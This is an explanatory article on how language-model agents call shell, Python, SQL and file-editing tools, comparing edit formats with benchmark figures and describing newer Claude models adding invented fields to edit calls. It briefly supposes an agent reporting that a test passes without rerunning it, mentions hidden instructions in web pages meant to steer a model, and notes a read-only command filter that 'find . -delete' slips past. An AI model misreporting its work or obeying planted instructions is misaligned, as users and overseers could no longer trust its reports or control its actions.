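# How language-model agents use the shell, Python, SQL and file editors, and how reliably they choose when to call a tool

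## How a language model calls a tool

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model works on a task over many steps, choosing each step based on the result of the last. The model outputs only text, so to open a file, run a test or look up a row in a database, it writes a tool call. This is text in an agreed format that gives the name of a tool and its arguments, and other software reads it and runs the tool. Agents that write programs, analyse data or manage servers do much of their work through the shell (where people type commands to an operating system), the Python programming language, SQL (a language for querying databases) and file editors.

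The harness is the program around the model that gives it a set of tools, checks and runs its calls, and returns the results. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers building on its Claude models, says, "The model never runs anything on its own." The model therefore gets information about what a call did only from the text the harness sends back, and this text differs a good deal between harnesses.

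### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle in Codex CLI, a coding agent from OpenAI that runs on the user's own machine. The harness first assembles a prompt out of general instructions, a list of tools, a note on the current folder and shell, and the user's request. Every tool on the list comes with a schema, a formal description of the arguments it accepts. A short one for a shell tool might look like this:

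```json
{
  "name": "shell",
  "description": "Run one command and return what it prints.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "command": {"type": "string"},
      "workdir": {"type": "string"}
    },
    "required": ["command"]
  }
}
```

The model reads tool definitions as additional text in its prompt. OpenAI inserts them into the system message, the instructions at the start of the prompt, in a syntax the model was trained on. On recent Claude models, the shell tool's definition adds 325 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) to the prompt, according to Anthropic's *Bash tool*, and the file editor's definition adds 974, according to Anthropic's *Text editor tool*.

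The model then writes either a message for the user or a tool call. If it writes a call, the harness parses the text, finds the tool, checks the arguments, runs the tool and adds both the call and its output to the end of the prompt. An identifier ties each output to its call, since a model may write several calls at once. The harness queries the model again with the longer prompt, and the cycle repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model ends the turn by writing a message with no call in it.

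A trajectory is the full record of a run, with each message, action and result in order. Anthropic trained Claude on thousands of successful trajectories that use the exact format of Anthropic's own shell and editor tools. The company says Claude calls these tools more reliably than equivalents that developers write themselves, and advises developers to prefer them, but it gives no figures for the difference.

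Codex does not rely on a stored conversation between queries, so its harness resends the whole conversation each time. The total text it sends therefore grows with the square of the number of steps. Codex adds new text only at the end of the prompt, so the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one and the server can reuse its earlier computation. When the conversation grows too long for the context window (the most text a model can handle in one query), the harness replaces it with a condensed version, and the model continues from there.

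Harness designers choose how strictly to check a tool call's arguments. Bolin lists the Codex shell tool with strict checking off and its command declared as an array, but the sample call in the same post passes the command as a single string. A strict check would reject that call, though the mismatch is probably a simplification for the blog post. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer a strict mode that makes arguments match the schema. Strict modes usually use constrained decoding, which prevents the model from generating any token that would break the format.

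### Early history

ReAct, a prompting method from 2022, had a model alternate between written reasoning and actions such as a search, with each result feeding the next round of reasoning. Toolformer, a model that Meta researchers published in 2023, learned to insert calls to a calculator or a search engine into its own text. In June 2023 OpenAI released function calling, which let developers describe functions by schema and have the model answer with a structured call. The programmer Simon Willison wrote on his blog that this was in effect an implementation of ReAct. In November 2024 Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets a separate program list its tools for any harness. OpenAI adopted it in March 2025.

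### One task through four interfaces

Take an invented task. A small shop keeps its orders in a database, `shop.db`, and a Python file, `report.py`, adds up the sales for each month. The test for March fails, and the user asks the agent to find out why and fix it. The model begins by running the test in the shell:

```json
{"id": "c1", "name": "shell",
 "arguments": {"command": "pytest -q tests/test_report.py"}}
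```

The harness runs the command and returns:

```json
{"id": "c1", "exit_code": 1, "stderr": "",
 "stdout": "E  assert 300 == 250\nFAILED test_march_total\n1 failed, 4 passed"}
```

A shell command returns two streams of text, standard output for results and standard error for errors, and an exit code, which is zero for success and usually nonzero for failure. Not every harness passes all of this to the model. OpenAI asks developers who use its *Shell* tool to capture both streams and the outcome, and Microsoft, which offers the same tool on Azure, shows a sample result with the exit code in its own field. Anthropic's shell tool merges the two streams so that error messages appear where they occurred, and the sample harness in Anthropic's guide returns no exit code. This hardly matters for a test run, because the text makes the failure plain. But `test -f settings.toml`, which checks whether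 a file exists, prints nothing either way, so the model needs the exit code to learn the answer.

The total is 50 too high. To see what goes into it, the model runs a few lines of Python:

```python
from report import load_orders
orders = load_orders("2026-03")
print(orders)
```

The output is `[(1, 120), (2, 130), (3, 50)]`, which lists three orders with their amounts. Python gives the model access to the program's own values, so it can call any function, store the result in a variable and print the parts that seem useful. When the code fails, Python prints an error trace that lists the chain of calls, with file names and line numbers, and ends with the type of error. If the model had misspelt `load_orders`, the trace would have ended in an import error containing the wrong name, which is normally enough for the model to correct the call.

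The third order accounts for the extra 50. The model turns to the database, asking first how the table is built and then for the rows:

```sql
SELECT sql FROM sqlite_master WHERE name = 'orders';
SELECT id, amount, status FROM orders WHERE month = '2026-03';
```

```
CREATE TABLE orders (id INTEGER, month TEXT, amount INTEGER, status TEXT)
1|120|paid
2|130|paid
3|50|cancelled
```

A database contains a list of its tables, their columns and the type of each column. This list is also called a schema, but it is unrelated to a tool's schema. The database has no rule for whether a cancelled order counts as a sale. In this example, the test's expected result of 250 determines the answer.

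Models commonly send SQL to the database through the shell, Python or a tool that the developer has written for the purpose. A Python script can also call other tools. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* describes a setup in which the model writes such a script, which runs inside a container, a sealed-off environment for running code. The script could query all twelve months in a loop and print only the ones that disagree, whereas separate calls might each need another pass through the model.

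What remains is the edit. The model views lines 12 and 13 of `report.py`, and the harness returns them with their numbers:

```
12:     "SELECT id, amount FROM orders "
13:     "WHERE month = ?", (month,)
```

It then asks for a replacement:

```json
{"id": "c5", "name": "edit",
 "arguments": {"command": "str_replace", "path": "report.py",
   "old_str": "WHERE month = ?",
   "new_str": "WHERE month = ? AND status != 'cancelled'"}}
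```

A model using a file editor specifies a place in the file by line number or by quoting the text there. Anthropic's editor uses line numbers for viewing and inserting, and quoted text for replacing. The quoted text must match the file exactly, including spaces, and appear only once. If it doesn't appear or appears more than once, the harness is supposed to leave the file unchanged and return an error. This is a clean failure, because the agent can tell that the edit wasn't made and try again. A silent failure occurs when the editor changes the wrong place and reports success.

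This one succeeds. The model runs the test again, gets exit code 0 and `5 passed`, and writes a closing message to the user.

### Reading, changing and keeping state

Viewing the file and querying the table changed nothing, while the edit changed the project. A mistaken read wastes a step, but a mistaken change may be hard to undo. Running the test can also change files, since a test can execute any code.

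Harnesses use the distinction between read-only commands and others to decide when to involve a person. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for permission before running shell commands in its manual mode, except for a built-in set of read-only ones. Sorting commands this way is hard. The sample filter in Anthropic's shell guide allows nine apparently harmless commands, including `find`, which searches for files. But it would also allow `find . -delete`, which deletes what it finds. Anthropic calls the filter a tripwire for obvious mistakes and says the real control is isolation, with the whole session running inside a container or virtual machine. Isolation can be incomplete too. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox covers only the shell tool that comes with Codex, so tools from outside suppliers have to enforce their own limits.

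SQL is easier to control, because reading and changing data mostly use different commands (`SELECT` versus `UPDATE`, `INSERT` or `DELETE`) and an administrator can give the agent a read-only account.

Interfaces also differ in what they keep between calls. Anthropic's shell tool keeps one shell process running, so a change of folder carries over to the next command. The default shell tool in OpenAI's Codex starts a new process for every call and takes the folder as an argument. Files stay on disk with both tools, but if a model writes `cd tests` in one call and `pytest` in the next, the tests will run in the right folder with Anthropic's tool and may run in the wrong one with Codex's.

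Python variables may also be lost or kept between calls. According to Anthropic's *Code execution tool*, Claude ordinarily writes a script to a file and runs it, and the variables disappear when the script ends. Newer versions of the tool can keep them if the developer turns on programmatic calling and sends each request to the same container. If the developer doesn't reuse the container, each request gets a new one, which doesn't have the files from the last request either.

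A persistent session saves effort, but it can break. A command that waits for a password blocks the shell until the harness kills the process and starts another, which loses the current folder and all settings. Anthropic warns that when Claude can run code in two places, such as Anthropic's container and the developer's own machine, it sometimes picks the wrong one or acts as if they shared files and variables.

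### Where a call can go wrong

Each pass through the loop involves several judgements: whether to call a tool, which one, with what arguments, what the result means, and whether the work is done. In *Terminal Agents*, a survey of agents that work through the command line, Bin, Yuan and colleagues (2026) give a finer breakdown into seven competences, including preparing the software environment, recovering from failure, and respecting permissions. They also argue that behaviour comes from the model, the interface, the harness and the surrounding system together, which makes it risky to attribute a failed run to the model alone.

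By default, the model decides whether to call a tool. It may call one for a task it could have done as well without it (tool overuse) or answer from memory when the answer needed a tool (tool underuse). Anthropic recommends tools for actions with side effects and for fresh or private data, and advises against them for translation, summaries and general knowledge. Developers could once override the model by forcing a call, but according to Anthropic's *Define tools*, several of the newest Claude models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, reject that setting with an error. With these models, developers can only request a call in the prompt.

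Choosing among tools gets harder as the list grows. OpenAI's soft suggestion is to offer fewer than 20 functions at the start of a turn, with a search tool to load others when needed. Anthropic recommends merging related operations into one tool and considers a detailed description by far the most important factor in how well a tool works. Both vendors see a great deal of use, but neither gives measurements to support its advice.

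A schema catches some errors in arguments, such as a missing field or a word where a number should be. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* reports that Claude will retry such a call two or three times, with corrections, before giving up. A poorly designed schema can allow contradictory arguments. OpenAI gives the example of a light switch with separate "on" and "off" arguments, which can both be true. No schema can catch a well-formed value that is simply the wrong one. If the model in the shop example had asked for March 2025, the query would have run and returned a plausible list of orders from the wrong year.

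Models often misread a result because the harness left part of it out. Long outputs have to be cut, and the sample code in Anthropic's shell guide keeps the first hundred lines and adds a note of the total number of lines. Pytest prints its summary of failures last, so after a long test run the model would not see the names of the failing tests unless it read the note and asked for the end of the output. Results can also be deliberately misleading. Text from a web page enters the same prompt as everything else, and OpenAI warns that it may contain hidden instructions meant to steer the model.

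Of these decisions, stopping has the fewest safeguards. A harness may end a run early at a token or step limit, but the basic loop treats any message without a tool call as the end of the work. In the shop example, the model reran the test before it reported. If it had skipped the rerun and written that the test now passes, the loop would have ended in the same way.

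## Editing files by line number or by quoted text

The model in the shop example changed `report.py` by quoting the text it wanted to replace. SWE-agent, a 2024 coding agent from Princeton University, would have required line numbers instead. Its developers have since moved to a different design, but they measured what each part of the original contributed.

### SWE-agent's viewer, search and editor

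Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-agent*, first studied agents in a plain Linux shell and found it poorly suited to editing. The shell has no simple command for changing a few lines in the middle of a file. A model could overwrite the whole file, copying out everything it wanted to keep, or use `sed`, a program that changes text by pattern and is awkward for anything longer than a line. Both methods print nothing on success, so the model didn't see what its edit had done. Searching also went badly, because models moved through folders with long chains of `cd`, `ls` and `cat`, or ran a text search that returned many irrelevant lines.

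Software built for human programmers didn't suit language models well either. The models of 2024 couldn't operate a graphical editor. They also couldn't skip over clutter as a person can, because a model has to process every token in its prompt, and irrelevant text can make its answers worse.

Yang and colleagues therefore added a few commands to the shell. The `open` command showed a file in a window of at most 100 numbered lines, with the number of lines above and below it. The model could scroll the window or jump to a line. Three search commands listed matching files or lines if there were 50 or fewer. Otherwise, the harness suggested a narrower query instead of showing the list. The `edit` command took a start line, an end line and the replacement text, and the harness then displayed the updated window.

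Before keeping an edit, the harness ran a linter, a program that checks code for errors without running it. If the edit had introduced a serious error, such as wrong indentation or an extra bracket, the harness discarded the edit, displayed the error with the code before and after, and prompted the model to try again. Without this check, a model that had broken the syntax of a passage tended to edit that passage repeatedly.

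The team tested the design on SWE-bench, a collection of 2,294 real issues from 12 Python projects. An agent solves a task if the project's tests pass after its changes. With GPT-4 Turbo, SWE-agent solved 12.5% of the tasks. On a subset of 300 it solved 54, against 33 for the same model with only the shell. The team then changed one part of the interface at a time and ran the subset again:

| Change to the interface | Tasks solved (of 300) | Tasks lost |
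|---|---|---|
| None | 54 (18.0%) | – |
| No edit command, only the shell's own methods | 31 (10.3%) | 23 |
| Search results shown one at a time | 36 (12.0%) | 18 |
| Viewer shows the whole file | 38 (12.7%) | 16 |
| Viewer shows 30 lines | 43 (14.3%) | 11 |
| No syntax check on edits | 45 (15.0%) | 9 |
| Prompt keeps all earlier outputs in full, not just the last five | 45 (15.0%) | 9 |
| No search commands | 47 (15.7%) | 7 |
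| No worked example in the prompt | 49 (16.3%) | 5 |

Removing the edit command hurt performance most. Showing search results one at a time, as many editors for people do, was worse than having no search commands, because models stepped through every match until they used up their budget or context window. The smallest differences may be partly due to chance, since the set of tasks SWE-agent solved varied a good deal from run to run.

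The paper's introduction reports a gain of 10.7 percentage points over the plain shell, but in that comparison only SWE-agent had a worked example in its prompt. The gain is 7 points when both agents have an example and 9 when neither does.

Even with these aids, GPT-4 Turbo made at least one edit that failed the syntax check in 51.7% of runs on the full benchmark. A model starting to edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually getting an edit accepted, but the chance dropped to 57.2% after one failure. Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o sort 248 unsolved runs by cause, and it attributed 23.4% of them to chains of failed edits.

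### What replaced it

Many harnesses now identify the text to edit by quoting it instead of giving line numbers, as Anthropic's editor does for replacements. SWE-agent also switched. When Kim, Hsu and colleagues (2026) used it and OpenHands, another open-source agent, as baselines in *CODESTRUCT*, both edited by replacing strings.

The team behind SWE-agent also built *mini-swe-agent 2.3.0*, a successor that gives the model only a shell. They write that much of their 2024 tooling is unnecessary now that models are more capable. The new agent solves more than 74% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked tasks. These tasks differ from the 300 above and the models are far stronger, so comparing the two scores reveals little about the interfaces. SWE-bench uses mini-swe-agent for a leaderboard of models because giving every model the same shell makes the comparison fairer.

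A strong model can evidently manage without a dedicated editor, but the shell's old weaknesses are still there. Suppose the model in the shop example ran this:

```
sed -i "s/WHERE month = ?/WHERE month = ? AND status != 'cancelled'/" report.py
```

If the text to be replaced isn't in the file, `sed` changes nothing and still returns exit code 0. If it is on three lines, `sed` changes all three. The model can detect either problem only by reading the file afterwards or running a test that covers the change.

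### One change in five formats

An edit has to specify both the new text and the place where it goes. Here is the whole of `report.py` before the fix:

```
 1: import sqlite3
 2:
 3: db = sqlite3.connect("shop.db")
 4:
 5:
 6: def month_total(month):
 7:   return sum(amount for _, amount in load_orders(month))
 8:
 9:
10: def load_orders(month):
11:   return db.execute(
12:     "SELECT id, amount FROM orders "
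13:     "WHERE month = ?", (month,)
14:   ).fetchall()
```

**Line range.** The model gives the first and last line to replace, in this case line 13 for both. In SWE-agent's syntax:

```
edit 13:13
    "WHERE month = ? AND status != 'cancelled'", (month,)
end_of_edit
```

An edit by line number is short because the model doesn't have to repeat the old code, but that also means the harness has no old code to compare with the file.

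**Unified diff.** This is the format that the version-control program Git uses to show changes. A header gives the line numbers, a minus sign marks each deleted line and a plus sign each added one, and up to three unchanged lines on either side provide context:

```
@@ -10,5 +10,5 @@
 def load_orders(month):
   return db.execute(
     "SELECT id, amount FROM orders "
-    "WHERE month = ?", (month,)
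+    "WHERE month = ? AND status != 'cancelled'", (month,)
   ).fetchall()
```

The header means the passage starts at line 10 and is five lines long both before and after the change. The model has to get these numbers right as well as the code.

**Search and replace.** The model quotes the old text and writes the new text under it, with no numbers:

```
<<<<<<< SEARCH
    "WHERE month = ?", (month,)
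=======
    "WHERE month = ? AND status != 'cancelled'", (month,)
>>>>>>> REPLACE
```

The `old_str` and `new_str` arguments of Anthropic's editor do the same job in a tool call. The call can also fail before the search begins if the model adds a field that isn't in the schema.

**Whole function.** The model names a function and writes out a complete new version:

```
replace function load_orders
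def load_orders(month):
  return db.execute(
    "SELECT id, amount FROM orders "
    "WHERE month = ? AND status != 'cancelled'", (month,)
  ).fetchall()
```

**Whole file.** The model writes out everything, and the harness overwrites the old file:

```
import sqlite3

db = sqlite3.connect("shop.db")

def month_total(month):
  return sum(amount for _, amount in load_orders(month))

def load_orders(month):
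  return db.execute(
    "SELECT id, amount FROM orders "
    "WHERE month = ? AND status != 'cancelled'", (month,)
  ).fetchall()
```

When the model rewrites the whole file, the harness doesn't need to find the text to change. This is practical for a file of 14 lines, but for one of 3,000 lines it is slow and expensive, and the model may accidentally alter something while copying. Some models shorten the output with a placeholder such as "rest of the code unchanged", which a harness can't turn back into code.

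### When the file has changed since the model read it

Suppose that after the model views `report.py`, a colleague adds an `import` line at the top. Everything moves down by one, so line 13 is now the `SELECT` line. The line-range edit overwrites that line and leaves the old `WHERE` line below it:

```
13:     "WHERE month = ? AND status != 'cancelled'", (month,)
14:     "WHERE month = ?", (month,)
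```

The tool reports success. SWE-agent's syntax check would catch this result, because Python needs a comma between the two lines. In a settings file with one independent setting per line, the same mistake would overwrite the wrong setting but leave valid code. The agent can also cause the shift itself by editing higher up in the file and then using the old line numbers.

*Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tested how well each format handles such changes, using 640 edits to 224 real Python files. Althoubi first wrote the correct final version of each file, then expressed the edit in each format and, in some trials, disturbed its location by changing the indentation or by adding or deleting lines above the target. Because the edits were correct, any failure came from the format or from the applier, the program that carries out the edit. Althoubi compared the result of each of the 23,040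 trials with the correct file and classed it as a success, a clean failure or a silent failure.

| Format | Correct, undisturbed | Correct, disturbed | Silent failure, disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search and replace, exact match | 100% | 17.6% | 0% |
| Search and replace, ignoring differences in spacing | 100% | 57.1% | 0% |
| Search and replace, fuzzy match | 100% | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Unified diff | 100% | 37.5–53.6% | 0% |
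| Line range | 100% | 0% | 99.1% |

After a shift of one line, no line-range edit worked, and 99.1% of the files were corrupted without an error. Such silent corruption is almost inevitable, because the line number still points to some line and the program applying the edit cannot detect that it is the wrong one. Althoubi counted every misplaced edit, including any that a syntax check would have caught afterwards. Even when no lines had shifted, 12.7% of edits addressed by function name changed the wrong function, because the file contained another with the same name.

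Exact search and replace never changed the wrong place, but it succeeded in only 17.6% of the disturbed trials. In the rest, the agent would have received an error and could have read the file again. A single different space prevents an exact match, so the method fails when code is reindented but not when code moves up or down. The success rate therefore depends heavily on which disturbances Althoubi chose, and it does not show how often exact matching works in practice.

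The result of zero silent failures depends on the applier as well as the format. Althoubi's applier rejected any edit whose quoted text appeared more than once in the file. When it edited the first match instead, exact matching failed silently in 2.0% of trials, and matching that ignores spacing did so in 2.3%.

Refusing ambiguous matches also blocks some good edits. *Copy-as-Decode* (2026) reports that 11 of 97 correct edits failed after a program converted them to search and replace, all because the quoted text appeared more than once in the file. Unified diffs avoided this by giving line numbers, but they used 17% to 64% more tokens than the paper's own format, which copies unchanged text by reference. A model can avoid the ambiguity in search and replace by quoting more of the surrounding code, but this makes the edit longer.

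Unified diffs also contain line numbers, but they did not fail the way line ranges did. Althoubi applied them with GNU `patch`, the standard program for applying diffs, which checks that the context lines match before it changes anything. If those lines have moved, `patch` looks for them nearby.

Fuzzy matching accepts the passage most similar to the quoted text, provided the similarity is above a threshold, so it is very tolerant of changed spacing. It went wrong in only 2.3% of single edits but in 39.3% of edits with several parts, mainly because each part quotes less text. A part that quotes only `).fetchall()` resembles the end of every query in the file, and the applier picks one. Having more parts also creates more chances of a mistake, but this explains little of the increase, since two parts that each failed 2.3% of the time would spoil about 4.5% of edits. In these trials the applier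 never rejected an edit, so all its mistakes went unreported.

Althoubi's applier, Robust-Apply, rejects an edit when the match is uncertain. It rejects quotations that are too short, then looks for a single exact match or a single match that ignores spacing. It falls back on a fuzzy match only if the similarity is at least 0.90 and exceeds that of the next-best candidate by at least 0.20. It made one silent error in 8,320 trials, but it applied only 51% of the disturbed single edits, compared with 98% for ordinary fuzzy matching. The stricter matching is better if nobody will check the result, but an agent that runs good tests after every edit may do better with the looser matching.

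The experiment doesn't show how often files change while an agent is working on them in real use. Althoubi created the disturbances artificially, used only Python, and tested only nine edits written by a model. A second set of 55 edits, from the widely used Python library requests, gave nearly the same rates, so the pattern at least doesn't depend on one collection of files.

### How accurately models write each format

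In real use the model also has to write the edit, and models make more mistakes in some formats than in others. Meta saw this while building an agent that repairs code after a test fails. In *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale*, Maddila, Tait and colleagues (2025) gave models a file and an instruction for each of 210 repairs, then reran the failing test after the patch. Given detailed instructions, Llama-405B succeeded on 53% of the repairs with search and replace, 30% with unified diffs and 26% with a compact format that lists only the changed lines and their numbers. With brief instructions, the success rates were 42%, 26% and 20%.

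In unified diffs, the model sometimes gave line numbers that didn't exist in the file. This compact format worked for changes of two or three lines, but the model got the numbering wrong in longer patches. Maddila and colleagues think search and replace is easier for models because they learned from ordinary code, in which lines don't begin with plus signs, minus signs or numbers. Meta adopted search and replace, using a smaller model it had trained on that format. Over three months, engineers merged 25.5% of the agent's fixes into Meta's code.

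Training a model on diffs doesn't remove the difficulty. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *To Diff or Not to Diff?*, trained copies of one small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, each on a different format, and tested them on five sets of editing problems:

| Format | Solved at first attempt (average) |
|---|---|
| Whole program | 57.1% |
| Diff located by quoted text, at least three lines of context | 54.4% |
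| Diff located by quoted text, shortest unique quotation | 45.7% |
| Unified diff, with line numbers added to the input | 37.7% |
| Unified diff | 33.2% |
| Unified diff without context, with line numbers added to the input | 31.1% |
| Unified diff without context | 14.1% |

Cheng and colleagues' unified diffs did much worse than Althoubi's, partly because a model wrote them and partly because the program that applied them ignored the context lines and used only the line numbers. A miscounted line therefore put the change in the wrong place. Numbering the input lines helped, especially when the diff had no context, but the results were still well below those for quoted text.

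Edits located by quoted text still scored slightly lower than rewriting the whole program. Cheng and colleagues think this is because a diff may begin in the middle of a loop and end before the loop does, and models were trained on little code like that. They tried replacing whole functions or smaller complete blocks, such as loops, still located by quoting the old code. With whole functions, the model solved 57.3% of problems, about the same as with full rewrites. When they trained it to choose the shorter of the function edit and the full program, it solved 58.0%, and on long programs this cut time and cost by more than 30%. The models were small and edited each program in a single pass, so current frontier models may well handle line numbers better.

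*SWE-Tester* (2026), which trains models to write tests that reproduce reported bugs, also uses search and replace, because models struggle with exact line numbers and formats that only edit functions can't change an import or a global constant.

### Addressing code by its structure

CODESTRUCT, a system from Kim and colleagues at Amazon Web Services, lets the model refer to code by name. For example, the model would write `report.py::load_orders` to read or change that function. One tool returns a complete function or class, or a list of what a large file contains. The other inserts, replaces or removes the named unit and adjusts the indentation. Like SWE-agent's editor, this second tool checks the syntax of the result and does not save the file if it is invalid.

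On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 solved 66.0% of tasks with ordinary text tools and 67.2% with this interface. GPT-5-mini went from 60.4% to 62.0%, and Qwen3-Coder from 61.2% to 66.2%. Two smaller Qwen models barely changed. GPT-5-nano improved the most, from 19.6% to 40.4%, and the number of its 500 runs that ended without a patch fell from 233 to 36.

For the three strongest models, failed edits per task fell by 76% to 88%, a much bigger change than in the number of tasks solved. Strong models usually recover from a failed edit, so preventing failures mainly saves them time and tokens. Reading by name seems to have mattered more than editing by name. Without the editing tool, GPT-5-mini solved 1.4 percentage points fewer tasks and cost 38.7% more to run. Without the reading tool, it solved 5.2 points fewer, which was worse than its result with the plain text interface.

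Names are not always unique, as Althoubi's 12.7% shows. CODESTRUCT reduces the risk of confusing two functions by letting the model add the class, so that `User.load` and `Order.load` are different addresses. Some names will still clash, since a Python property's getter and setter can have the same name within one class. Kim and colleagues counted failed edits but not edits to the wrong function, so we can't tell from their figures how often such mix-ups happen.

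### Line numbers paired with quoted lines

GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, has gone back to line numbers in a new form. The model in Microsoft's *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) suggests a programmer's next edits as they type. Each patch gives a file and a line number, then at least one old line to delete, then any new lines:

```
/shop/report.py:13
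-    "WHERE month = ?", (month,)
+    "WHERE month = ? AND status != 'cancelled'", (month,)
```

To insert a line, the model deletes a neighbouring line and writes it back with the new one. Microsoft found in early experiments that requiring an old line in every patch made the model less likely to get line numbers wrong by one, but it gives no figure. The prompt also shows the file with its lines numbered.

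A patch that gives both the line number and the quoted text avoids some problems of using either alone. If the same text appears in three places, the number shows which one to edit. If the number is wrong, the quoted line will usually differ from the line in the file, and the harness can refuse the edit. After the colleague's new `import`, for example, line 13 would contain `SELECT`, but the patch would quote `WHERE`. The harness can miss a wrong number if it points to an identical line, such as another closing bracket.

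This protection works only if something compares the quotation with the file at the right time. One of Microsoft's 17 rules for a valid patch is that the first deleted line must match the numbered line in the prompt. Microsoft uses the rules to filter training data, reward the model during training and evaluate it. This comparison catches miscounting but misses later changes to the file, because the prompt contains the file as it was when the model read it. To catch those changes, the editor has to repeat the comparison with the current file just before applying the patch.

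The tool *hashline edit* reduces how much text the model has to quote. It labels each line with its number and a two-letter code computed from the line's content, such as `42#VK`, and the model uses this label to identify the line it wants to edit. Before applying the edit, the tool recomputes the code and rejects the edit if the code has changed. The codes use 16 possible letters, which gives 256 combinations, so a wrong line would pass by chance about once in 256 times.

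Pairing therefore keeps a wrong line number from silently damaging the file, as long as the harness checks the pair and rejects a mismatch. The objection that models write numbers badly is also weaker now, at least for a model trained on the format. In Microsoft's early versions, 2.4% to 12.2% of responses containing an edit broke one of the 17 rules. After reinforcement learning, in which the model practises and earns rewards for good answers, the median error rate across nine versions was 0.56%.

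A patch can follow the format's rules and still insert a line in the wrong place. Microsoft found that its model sometimes wrote the right line but put it one or a few lines away from where it belonged. For example, when a programmer was adding a `password` field after `email` throughout a file, the model might put `password` before `email`. Comparing the line number with the quoted line doesn't catch this mistake, because the two agree. Microsoft corrected 355 examples of the mistake, repeated them five times in the training data and added a separate grader to detect it. During that round of training, the share of insertions that the grader passed rose from 73.2% to 76.9%. A Copilot user can see and reject a misplaced line before it enters the file, but an agent that applies its own edits has to notice the mistake by rereading the file or running a test.

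## Newer Claude models adding invented fields to an edit tool

A harness can reject an edit even when the model has chosen the right place and written the right text. *Better Models* (Ronacher, July 2026) describes this happening with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, which added invented fields to their edit tool calls. Older Claude models did not.

Armin Ronacher works on Pi, a small open-source coding agent. Zechner (2026), who created Pi, brought it to Ronacher's company, Earendil, that April. Pi competes with Anthropic's Claude Code, so Ronacher isn't a neutral observer, but he published enough detail for others to judge the case.

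### A correct edit in an invalid call

Pi's edit tool takes a file path and a list of replacements, each with an old text and a new text, so one call can make several changes. Earlier versions also accepted a simpler format for a single edit. According to Pi's *Changelog*, the developers made the list the only format because accepting both was causing invalid calls.

Here is a valid call next to an invalid one of the kind Ronacher saw:

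```
Valid                           Invalid

{                               {
  "path": "report.py",            "path": "report.py",
  "edits": [                      "edits": [
    {                               {
      "oldText": "totl",              "oldText": "totl",
      "newText": "total"              "newText": "total",
                                      "requireUnique": true
    }                               }
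  ]                               ]
}                               }
```

The extra field came at the end of the object, and its name varied. Ronacher's list includes `id`, `matchCase`, `in_file`, `notes`, `cost`, `children` and `oldText2`. In the invalid calls he inspected, the old and new texts were byte-for-byte correct. Pi checks arguments before it edits anything, so it rejected these calls without changing the file and returned an error, and the model usually tried again.

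### How often it happened

A fresh request to edit a file never triggered the error. It appeared in longer sessions, in which the model had read files, diagnosed a problem and then written an edit of several lines, but not in all of them. Ronacher could reproduce it only by continuing a session recorded by a user, Petr Baudis. He then varied the conditions for Opus 4.8:

| Condition | Invalid edit calls |
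|---|---|
| Fresh prompt asking for an edit | None |
| Baudis's session, continued | About 20% |
| The same, with earlier reasoning removed from the history | About half as many |
| Baudis's session with strict mode on | None |

Ronacher doesn't give the number of attempts, which matters most for the third row. With 20 attempts per condition, for example, halving the rate would mean two failures instead of four, which could easily be chance. The 20% rate comes from a session chosen because it went wrong, so the rate in ordinary use is probably lower. He gives no separate figures for Sonnet 5 or the older models, and he didn't test Claude Fable.

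Retries keep the damage from these errors small. If each attempt failed independently 20% of the time, three attempts in a row would fail in 0.8% of cases, and an edit would take 1.25 calls on average. Attempts within one session are unlikely to be independent, though, because the history that led to the first error is still in the prompt for the second attempt. Each retry also requires another pass through the model.

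### The token after the closing quote

Anthropic doesn't publish the exact format of Claude's tool calls. As far as Ronacher can tell, Claude writes a simple argument, like a file path, as plain text between tags, but writes a list of objects as JSON inside a tag. The new text of an edit may therefore be a JSON string several hundred tokens long, with every quotation mark and line break escaped. After closing that string, the model writes either a brace to end the object or a comma to start another field, and the invented fields appear when it writes the comma.

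A model chooses a token by giving every token in its vocabulary a probability and drawing one at random. Constrained decoding adds a step before the draw. Software tracks which part of the format the model is writing, sets the probability of every illegal token to zero and scales up the rest to total 100%. With invented probabilities, and ignoring spaces and line breaks, the choice after the closing quote might look like this:

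| Next token | No constraint | Must be valid JSON | Must fit Pi's schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| `}` | 79% | 79.8% | 100% |
| `,` | 20% | 20.2% | 0% |
| Anything else | 1% | 0% | 0% |

Requiring valid JSON hardly helps, because an object with an extra field is still valid JSON. The error disappears when the output must match the tool's schema, because the model can only close the object once it has written both permitted fields. It can write a comma after the closing brace, since the list may contain another edit.

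In strict mode, Anthropic compiles the tool's schema into a grammar, a set of rules for what the model may write next. This prevents invented fields only if the schema forbids extra fields. JSON Schema, the standard language for describing arguments, allows them by default, so the examples in Anthropic's *Strict tool use* set `additionalProperties` to false.

The software also has to recognise where a call begins, because the model must be free to write ordinary text elsewhere. Ronacher writes that OpenAI's open gpt-oss models output a marker announcing that JSON follows, so the serving software can switch on the constraint at that point. Software that can apply the constraint doesn't always apply it to every call. The open-source program mistral.rs, which runs models, enforces the schema by default for built-in tools such as web search and Python, but only on request for a developer's own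 tools, according to its documentation page *Strict tool calling*.

### What strict mode costs

Compiling a schema takes work, so providers limit how complex a schema can be. @aeye's *Strict Mode*, the documentation of a software library for calling models, lists Anthropic's limits for one request: 20 strict tools, 24 optional parameters, and 16 parameters that accept more than one type. An agent connected to several outside services can easily exceed these limits. The library then silently makes the lowest-priority tools non-strict to keep the request from failing, so a developer may believe a tool is strict when it isn't.

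Pi had a similar problem. Releasebot's *Earendil Works Release Notes* (2026) describes a setting that tries strict mode first and falls back to ordinary calls when Claude rejects the tools as too complex. Until a fix in November, Pi retried strict mode on every turn, so each turn began with a rejected request. Another fix that month turned strict mode off by default for Mistral's models because tool calls from Mistral Large 4 were stalling for minutes.

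Ronacher had been wary of constrained decoding because it can reduce the quality of a model's output, but the Pi case made him more favourable to it. Quality can drop because the software blocks tokens one at a time, so a model that has started towards an answer the format doesn't allow has to finish some other way.
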